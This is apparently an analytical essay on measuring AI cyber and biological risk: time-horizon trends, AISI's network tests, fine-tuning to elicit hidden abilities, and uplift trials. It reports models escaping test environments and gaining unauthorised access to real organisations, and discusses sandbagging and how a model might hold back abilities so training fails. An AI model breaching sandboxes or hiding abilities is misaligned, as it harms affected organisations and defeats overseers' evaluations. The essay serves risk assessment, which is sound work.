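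Newer models gain more from a larger budget, probably because they are better at noticing and fixing their mistakes. The larger budget raised one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. If an older model's horizon were 10 minutes with either budget, the newer model's would be 4 times as long with the small budget and 24 times as long with the large one. AISI found that the trend across models released in the previous year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

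A token cap lowers the best models' measured horizons most, so it makes both their ability and the pace of progress look too low. A single trend line also hides how uneven progress is, since newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

### Two revisions of the doubling time

AISI kept the 2.5 million cap for its trend because it made the results for old and new models comparable, and because without it the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. Even under this cap, AISI revised its estimate of the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 months in February 2026, which raised the estimated growth in horizons from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold a year.

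A trend 60% steeper than the revised one would mean doubling every 2.9 months, or growing about 17-fold a year. This is only illustrative, because AISI measured the 60% difference on a narrower range of models. But it suggests that the choice of budget may matter as much as the revision that attracted attention.

The 4.7-month estimate did not depend on any one model. Leaving out a single model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's data on software gave a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. The human times are less reliable, because AISI had timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest.

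Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above the trend, but AISI's test was too easy to measure how far above. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, even with the cap, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. AISI did not know whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

### Was Mythos Preview exaggerated?

Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026 with an unusually strong warning. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that the company would give the model only to selected technology and security firms because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

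AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* supported part of this. On puzzles that AISI rates as expert level, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. On average it completed 22 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed to finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment. Because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network, the test showed little about its ability to attack the equipment.

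Anthropic then gave AISI a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally good versions would show a gap that large about a quarter of the time by chance. The Cooling Tower result is more informative because no model had finished it before. These results came from a different version, but a reader who followed only the name "Mythos Preview" would have seen AISI reverse its finding within a few weeks.

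Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests, and that its launch had not caused a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and distinguished finding a flaw in software from writing an exploit, a working method of taking advantage of the flaw. The argument had treated these as one skill.

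Epoch AI combined about fifteen exploit tests into an index and estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months). Some people who saw no difference between the two models had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview. Others had relied on tests where both models were already close to the maximum score.

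The claim of a leap in finding flaws is less well supported. At 21 organisations, the number of recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also offering up to $100 million in free use of its models to people who looked for flaws, and people who search more will find more flaws even if the model is no better at finding them. The security start-up AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw is presumably easier than finding it unprompted in a large program.

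The software library curl was a harder test because people had already checked it thoroughly, including with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model worked better than earlier tools. Elsewhere, the model seemed to raise fewer false alarms than older models, which saves people time.

Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were more than hype, but that its advantage in finding flaws was unclear. Anthropic may therefore have overstated how new that ability was. If older models could have found many of the same flaws, earlier assessments had underrated them, and the surge in April and May happened partly because people were finally paying for the search.

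### A harder network that lasted one test

In April, AISI stressed that its simulated networks were easier targets than most real ones. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and a model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. So AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger protection and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models got in without human help on every completed run. The slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026).

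GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Even a model with a true success rate of 78% would do that only about 5% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra is very reliable on this network. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that its median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. The medians for GPT-6 Astra were 42.6 hours and $429. A cap of 2.5 million tokens would have stopped GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run about 3% of the way through.

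Several features of the test made the task easier than AISI had intended or than a real company would be:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results show ability and not what a member of the public could get from these products.
- No security staff were watching the network or responding.
- One of the usual protections was off for technical reasons.
- A configuration mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI had planned.

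The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. But AISI thought that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results, and it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes AISI's description of the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". That description is fair for this network but less clearly true for a real company, whose defenders might catch an intruder during the 15 hours a typical run took.

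The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped AISI with the design, took a similar view. It considered it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some UK company networks, especially those that fall short of basic standards, but said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. It told organisations that any assessment of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date.

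### Tests that reached real companies

By then, models had broken into real systems, though no tester had set out to attack one. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that they had reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

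Anthropic responded by searching its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to an organisation's systems. According to Axios, a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. AISI reported a separate incident on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that testers in that case had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and that the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

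Anthropic's first count of incidents was too low. It had used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed some runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these runs in August while collecting records to share with METR, and Anthropic found a fourth incident in them. The break-in involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and dated from January, about seven months earlier. The count rose because Anthropic searched its existing records more thoroughly, not because of a newer model. Investigators of ordinary crime rarely have the attacker's full transcript, so they probably miss a larger share of incidents.

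Google's and Meta's models also reached real systems during tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in most of the cases across the four companies, the models used basic methods such as reusing exposed login details. These incidents weaken the objection that simulated networks are unrealistically easy to break into, since some real organisations were easy to break into too. They are poor evidence about well-defended targets. They also don't measure how much the models would help criminals, because no criminal was involved and, at least in Anthropic's cases, the models were running without their usual safeguards.

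### What attackers did in 2026

In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform hacking and defence within months. In late September, software makers were issuing security fixes at a record rate, but attacks had not risen comparably. On 3 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre still saw no matching rise in the exploitation of software flaws, although it forecast one (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

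Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. This is consistent with the earlier statement, which compared attacks with the surge in newly discovered flaws. Attackers could have switched to AI tools without the total number of attacks rising as fast as the number of known flaws. Reporting may also have lagged, because companies take time to notice a break-in and work out how it happened.

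*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers combined software designed for authorised security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. Most were not using anything like the models that solved Zero Energy. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new. The NCSC said that the tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked, and that standard security practice would have prevented nearly all of what it had seen.

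The NCSC nevertheless described "an uplift in capability". The AI tools worked faster than people, searched more exhaustively and cost little to run at scale, so weaknesses that might once have gone unnoticed for years could be found in minutes. The uplift was more in the number of attacks people could carry out than in the kind. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) had made a similar prediction, judging AI highly likely to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but unlikely to change their goals.

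This falls well short of the most dramatic warnings, but it is a record of the attacks that are easiest to see. The tools were noisy, which made them easy to detect, and the NCSC cautioned that future ones might be stealthier. Anyone already using AI for quiet attacks by new methods would be less likely to appear in the reports, so the finding that the attacks were not novel may hold only for those that were detected.

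## Fine-tuning a model to find its worst case

Some of the attackers that the NCSC described in November 2026 used cheap open models, which users can retrain after a tester has evaluated them. Many users have neither the skill nor the motive to make a model more dangerous, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so the concern is mainly about a few determined ones. But *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it to their own work.

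If better tests show that a closed model is more dangerous than anyone thought, the developer can add safeguards or withdraw it. A developer cannot take back an open-weight model once people have copied it, so the estimate made before release has to be good enough. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore treats ordinary tests as a lower bound on the worst case, and recommends that before publishing a model, developers fine-tune it as an attacker might.

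Fine-tuning can be useful for testing closed models too, because a model may have an ability that none of the tester's prompts bring out.

### Abilities hidden behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, studied when fine-tuning recovers an ability that a model has but does not show. Few natural examples are known, so they trained models to do a task well if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Then they tried to recover the good performance by fine-tuning, without using the password. They could tell how much they had recovered by comparing the result with the model's performance when given the password.

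The main tasks were writing code, solving maths problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering multiple-choice exam questions. Fine-tuning on examples of correct answers brought the models close to their full performance on every task except explaining mistakes. When the answers were long, a single example often recovered most of the hidden ability. The multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a model can learn much less from a one-letter answer.

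Demonstrations from one area of maths also unlocked the others, even when each area had its own password, but fine-tuning on subjects outside the locked set was not very effective. This is a problem for testers who use a harmless substitute because they do not want to train a model on a dangerous task.

Poor demonstrations also caused failures. When the examples came from a weaker model that often made mistakes, the locked models outperformed that model but often stayed far below their own full ability, however many examples they were trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues thought this weakened the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which had used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The same problem would arise if a model were better at a task than any human who could demonstrate it.

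If testers have no good demonstrations but can recognise a correct answer, they can use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training reinforces the successful ones. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in explaining mistakes. It did worse on maths, because the locked model was imitating a model that was very bad at maths, and so produced few correct solutions to reinforce.

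These experiments used models of about seven billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and researchers had installed the locks deliberately. Later work has mostly supported the main finding, but has not settled whether it holds for models that researchers did not deliberately lock. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) also got good results from training models with 70 billion parameters that had learned to sandbag, or underperform on purpose. It warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags because of goals it has developed itself. It tested only ten models, too few to estimate how often the method fails.

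By August 2026, researchers had a competing method to fine-tuning. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a method that works on a model's internal activity and needs only about 40 pairs of honest and sandbagged answers, though it reached its limit on a tougher kind of lock. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) still takes it as established that anyone with a model's parameters can bring out hidden ability by fine-tuning.

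### OpenAI retrains its own open model

The password experiments were about recovering an ability that a model already had, but an attacker can also try to train in a new one. Before OpenAI published the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. Developers of other recent open-weight models had estimated possible harm by reporting how often their models refused unsafe requests, which doesn't measure what a model could do after retraining.

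Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They modified an open-weight model so that it almost never refused requests. They then used reinforcement learning to train one version for biology, with access to a web browser, and another for hacking, on 264 security puzzles. They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, with open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

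| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | one point better | about the same as Moonshot's Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | worse | slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | worse | no clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | worse | clearly better |
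| Four outside biology tests, on average | about the same | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | worse | not compared |
| Simulated networks, without hints | both 0% | not compared |

Fine-tuning greatly improved the model's biology results, partly because the model stopped refusing to answer. On the long-answer test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, so its score greatly understated its ability. The fine-tuned version beat the human expert baseline of about 20% on that test, but it was still worse than experts at finding errors in protocols.

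In hacking, the gain on professional-level puzzles was too small to distinguish from chance. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Web access did not help much, and most failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues also tried having the model imitate successful solutions and using a scaffold that chose among several possible next steps, but no method added more than four percentage points.

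They estimated how far repeated attempts could go with the formula

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where p is the chance of success on one attempt and α allows for the fact that a model tends to repeat its mistakes. If α were 0.5, for example, 100 attempts would be worth only 10 independent ones. On the professional puzzles, they estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to reach 75%. That may be feasible on downloaded code, but probably not unnoticed on a live network.

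According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the High capability threshold. A model at that threshold could, for instance, give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI also asked whether publishing the model would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology, and found that another open-weight model already scored about as well on most tests. Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision to publish, but the study was not meant to determine the overall level of risk.

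The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstated the danger that gpt-oss added, because OpenAI did not fine-tune the others in the same way. The comparison with o3 was less reassuring than it looks, because it relied on o3 being below High, and the fine-tuned model was about as good as o3 on the outside biology tests. OpenAI had already begun treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so o3 may not have been far below that level.

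### Was it really the worst case?

Wallace and colleagues tried to find the ceiling on misuse, but they acknowledge that they may not have reached it. Their scaffolds were simple, and their training data were limited, with many cryptography puzzles but no real, previously unknown software flaws. They also did not train gpt-oss on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. They doubted that an attacker could gain much quickly by doing so, because gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained on about twice as much biology data.

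The result is therefore best understood as a strong lower bound, measured with mid-2025 methods. Anyone who treats it as an upper bound has to argue that no attacker would do better.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains when that argument works. If the test team has more skill and labour than the people who might misuse a model, those people probably can't get it to do anything the team can't. A team of 100 full-time contractors, for example, would probably outdo all the lone terrorists who might try. By this standard, OpenAI's study is good evidence about what individuals and small groups could have done with gpt-oss in August 2025.

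Fine-tuning tests are much weaker evidence about later years. Outside researchers keep publishing better scaffolds and training methods, and no test team can anticipate everything the research community will discover. Redwood Research proposes forecasting improvements and repeating the tests as methods advance. The team can read the same papers as terrorists, so it should stay ahead of them. This works for a closed model, because the developer can respond if a later test shows that the danger has increased. Retesting an open-weight model would also reveal the increase, but by then the developer could not withdraw the model, so it has to allow for future methods before publishing the weights.

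The limit can also fail if the model itself holds back, and Redwood Research devotes most of its argument to this possibility. A developer may have good reason to think it unlikely, either because the model can't work out how to sandbag or because its scores fit the pattern of earlier models. Otherwise, the developer has to train the behaviour away, which works only if the model also holds back on the tasks used for training. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five. If the model hides only its ability to conspire with other AI systems, and that task is in the test half, the training may never correct it.

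Training can also fail because people cannot demonstrate or recognise the model's best work. A model might also deliberately avoid its best strategies, so that reinforcement learning has no successes to reinforce. Redwood Research thinks testers could often counter this by telling the model which strategy to try and checking that it does. It calls how well elicitation works "a messy empirical question" and recommends testing the method on models built to underperform, as Greenblatt and colleagues did. Those tests can only confirm that a method recovers abilities the researchers already knew the model had.

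### How common such tests are

In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues wrote that major AI companies planned to fine-tune models when testing for dangerous abilities. It is unclear how many now do so for specific dangers. OpenAI's study is a clear example, and METR's guidelines recommend the practice. But in November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* still argued that developers should treat such tests as necessary before open-weight release, which suggests the tests are not yet routine.

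### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot instead tried to make its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro less capable of hacking before publishing it. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot had noticed that its models got better at finding and exploiting software flaws as it trained them more. It traced this to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

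Moonshot tested the effect on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model got the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to write a working exploit. A version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

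The cuts raised the failure rate from 9.5% to 19% but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Ordinary coding skill probably accounts for much of the remaining improvement.

The figures also show that the small gain OpenAI found in 2025 is not a general limit on what later training can add. Kimi's launch post describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more post-training. That training took K3, an open-weight model, from 33.3% to as much as 90.5%, whereas OpenAI's hacking-specific training had barely improved gpt-oss. The two cases are not closely comparable, because K3 has more than 20 times as many parameters as gpt-oss and Moonshot may have spent far more than OpenAI's imagined attacker could. Still, because K3's weights were public, K3.1 Pro shows what somebody with enough data and computing power could have made from K3, whereas it would count only as a newer system if K3 had been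 closed.

To justify the release, Moonshot said that it did not want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. By its own count, DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so the cuts also moved K3.1 Pro from above that rival to below it. OpenAI had reasoned similarly about gpt-oss in biology, but Wallace and colleagues warned against relying on such comparisons alone. If each new open-weight model scored 4 points more than the last, no single release would look like a significant advance, but ten would add 40 points.

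### Would retraining restore what Moonshot removed?

Maier describes no test in which Moonshot tried to train the lost ability back in, so the 81% is a score for the model as published. Research on other models offers some evidence that removing data can have lasting effects. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers removed text on dual-use biology from the data before training. The models still did badly on tests of dangerous knowledge after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites findings that filtering takes orders of magnitude more computing power to undo than other safeguards.

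The effect of suppressing knowledge during this first stage of training may last even longer. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in and trained a one-billion-parameter model to be worse at medicine while it learned everything else. Reaching the level of an unfiltered model then took more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as it did after filtering alone. By contrast, fine-tuning could rapidly undo attempts to make a finished model forget.

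These results may not carry over to K3.1 Pro. Moonshot built it from K3 and removed security material only from the later training, so anything K3 had learned about security may still be there. Filtering works by preventing a model from learning a subject, but K3.1 Pro already solves 81% of the tasks. The version that scored 90.5% shows that the same base model can reach that level if its training includes security material. Nobody outside Moonshot knows how much computing power that took, but an attacker starting from the released model would have only 9.5 points to recover.

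An attacker may be able to recover some of the loss without retraining the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a model can get missing knowledge from outside tools such as online search. That would help an attacker more when the model lacks facts than when it lacks the skill to use them.

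## Biological weapons: knowledge tests, forecasts and a laboratory trial

It is hard to estimate how much AI helps people make biological weapons, because much of the relevant biology has been online for years. Users can often look up what a model doesn't know. A correct answer to a dangerous question gives uplift only if the person asking could not otherwise have found or used the information.

Researchers also have very few real attacks to learn from. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University, quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, counts fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. Estimates of the risk therefore rely on tests of models, trials with volunteers and expert judgement.

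### An hour in a classroom

One of the earliest published warnings came from a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) describe how three groups of three or four people without scientific training spent an hour asking GPT-4 and other chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four viruses, outlined how a person could obtain them, and pointed to published methods. Some chatbots occasionally refused, but the groups easily got round these refusals. Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots would make pandemic viruses widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified them, "even to people with little or no laboratory training".

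Nobody in the class tried to make anything. Soice and colleagues acknowledged that chatbots could not yet guide a novice to reliably cause a pandemic, and that none of the four viruses was especially likely to cause a deliberate one. Smallpox would certainly cause a pandemic if released, but they thought non-scientists could not obtain it, and they doubted that the other three would spread well enough. They called their work a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous experiment.

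The exercise had no comparison group using only the internet, and participants could also use search engines on their own devices, so nobody can tell how much the chatbots added. The online essay *Propaganda or Science* checked the sources behind a policy paper that argued for banning powerful open models. It found that, apart from statements by Anthropic based on unpublished data, the only evidence on biology was one "experiment" without a control group, apparently the MIT class.

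The objection is right about uplift. The class established that chatbots would discuss these subjects with almost anyone and that their safeguards were weak, but the warning about untrained people making viruses went well beyond these findings about the chatbots.

### Two studies with comparison groups

RAND (2024), a US research institute, ran a study that included the missing comparison with internet access alone. Fifteen teams of researchers played hostile groups planning a biological attack. RAND randomly gave some teams language models from the summer of 2023 as well as the internet, and gave the others only the internet. Experts found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were (p = 0.64).

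In a larger study, also published in 2024, OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students. According to DailyAI's *OpenAI says GPT-4 could help you make a bioweapon, maybe* (2024), some participants in each group had GPT-4 and the internet while the rest had only the internet, and the experts given GPT-4 used a research version without the usual safeguards. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant.

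RAND's p-value of 0.64 means that if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. It is not the probability that the models made no difference, so it does not show that AI gave no uplift, although many people read these results that way.

A small study can easily miss a real effect. Suppose 20% of people can complete a task with the internet and 40% can with AI. AI has doubled the success rate, but if a researcher tests 25 people in each group, a standard statistical test will fail to show a statistically significant uplift about two-thirds of the time.

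The 2024 studies are better evidence against very large effects than against moderate ones, which they cannot rule out. If the chatbots of 2023 had routinely turned hopeless plans into workable ones, 15 teams would probably have been enough to show it. The studies also provide little evidence about later models.

### A virology test that fell early

In spring 2025, the nonprofit SecureBio introduced the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing problems in virus experiments. Its designers wanted questions that people could not answer from textbooks or a quick search. Each question lists several statements, and a model or person must select all the true ones and no false ones. Expert virologists average about 22%, even with internet access.

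OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the virologists, including on questions in their own specialities. Jasper Götting, who led the work, told Transformer that his team was shocked. The questions were meant to draw on tacit knowledge, know-how that people find hard to write down and usually learn by practice. Götting came to suspect that some of this knowledge seems tacit only because people need years of experience to hold so many scattered facts in mind, whereas a language model can hold them without that experience.

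The result also came sooner than most forecasters expected. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The median estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on SecureBio's test. Most of those surveyed did not expect AI to do so before 2030. The institute and SecureBio then tested o3 and found that it had reached this level by April 2025, within months of the survey.

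The two figures are consistent only if reaching that level soon seemed unlikely. If someone estimates the risk at 0.3% overall and at 1.5% if some event happens, they can give that event at most a 20% chance, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. If they then learn that the event has happened, they should raise their estimate to about 1.5%. This calculation is only a rough check on the group, because the two medians may come from different people.

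The institute's second survey, which began later in 2025, suggests that experts did not do this. Its median for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the definition was slightly broader and o3 had already matched the top team. The second panel was not the same group, and some of its members may not have known about the o3 result. People who answer such a question may also imagine a world where AI has become far more useful to attackers, and then see AI reach the high test score without the other changes they imagined.

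### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest test of whether AI helps beginners with physical laboratory work is the trial by Hong and colleagues at Active Site, a research nonprofit. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each participant could spend up to 156 hours in a fully equipped laboratory.

Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the best models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with the companies' safety filters off. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. Participants received no instructions for the tasks, so they had to work out what to do and which materials to use. Staff who did not know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the standard.

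The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together these stand in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with AI managed all three, and so did five with the internet alone. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also gives the results for each task:

| Task | With AI | Internet alone |
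| --- | --- | --- |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (extra task) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

If two more people with AI had completed the core tasks, that group would have had the higher success rate. The confidence interval for AI's effect ranges from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of participants would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. At the much lower rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

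Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model that accounted for each task's difficulty and each person's skill. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10% of beginners could do such a task with the internet, about 14% could do it with AI, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 26%. They estimated the chance that AI helps at all at about 85%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered in advance.

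Other results also suggest a modest benefit. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results, because someone who completes one step is more likely to complete the next. People with AI also grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI and 63% of those without it grew cells successfully, a statistically significant difference. With so many comparisons, though, one or two such results could arise by chance.

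The participants may not have used the models as well as they could have. They had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. But people who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. During the trial, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

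Even a participant who passed every task would have been far from making a weapon. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, split the work into separate tasks, and used a virus that is easier to make than influenza. But a determined person could take longer than eight weeks and use better models than those of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

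### What forecasters expected, and how they reacted

Before anyone knew the results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these medians for the share of participants who would complete all three core tasks:

| Group | Internet alone | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
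| 30 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists know the work best, but their forecasts were the least accurate. They expected 30% of beginners to succeed even without AI, more than four times the actual rate. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. The groups were small, so their ranking by accuracy is tentative.

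The forecasters clearly overestimated how many people with AI would succeed. Four successes out of 77 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%, less than half the 27% they predicted. They may have been less wrong about how much AI would help, because they expected it to raise the success rate from 12% to 27%, and that 2.25-fold increase lies inside the trial's interval for the effect of AI. The trial therefore gives strong evidence that mid-2025 models did not make novices competent, but much weaker evidence that they did not double a novice's small chance of success.

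Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 people answered again, knowing the trial's results. On the risk of an outbreak in 2028 that causes at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 did not change them and 9 raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's results most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

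This was a small change for a result that had surprised most of them, and a small one beside their disagreements. In the first survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold spread. (The spread was much narrower in the second survey, perhaps because they had also seen one another's answers.)

A small change makes sense, partly because the trial measured models from 2025, while the forecast was about 2028. The forecasters also saw only a loose connection between success in the trial and an outbreak. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial. Their median estimate of the risk was 0.3% if only 5% of the people with AI succeeded and 1.3% if half did, so a tenfold rise in laboratory success raised the estimate about fourfold.

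The trial changed their expectations of AI in the laboratory much more. Before it, they had expected 27% of people using models that already existed to succeed. Afterwards, they predicted that 7% of people with AI would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030. The experts in the first survey had predicted that models would pass a virology test much later than they did, so the new forecasts may be an overcorrection.

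### Why the novices failed

Some people thought the trial confirmed that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge that no chatbot can pass on, which would mean that better models will add little. Others thought the models had not been good enough. If they are right, better models could add a lot.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis based on the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. The paper focuses on assembling DNA, the one task where the AI group had done slightly worse. Part of that task is a puzzle that people can solve at a computer before starting the lab work, so AI should have helped.

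In the original analysis, 56 of the 77 people with AI appeared to have solved the puzzle. Only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested that most had failed at the hands-on work. But many of the 56 had requested several possible materials, with the right ones among them. Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people had used in their last attempt. Of the 60 people who had requested anything, 27 had used the wrong materials and another 4 had used the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded.

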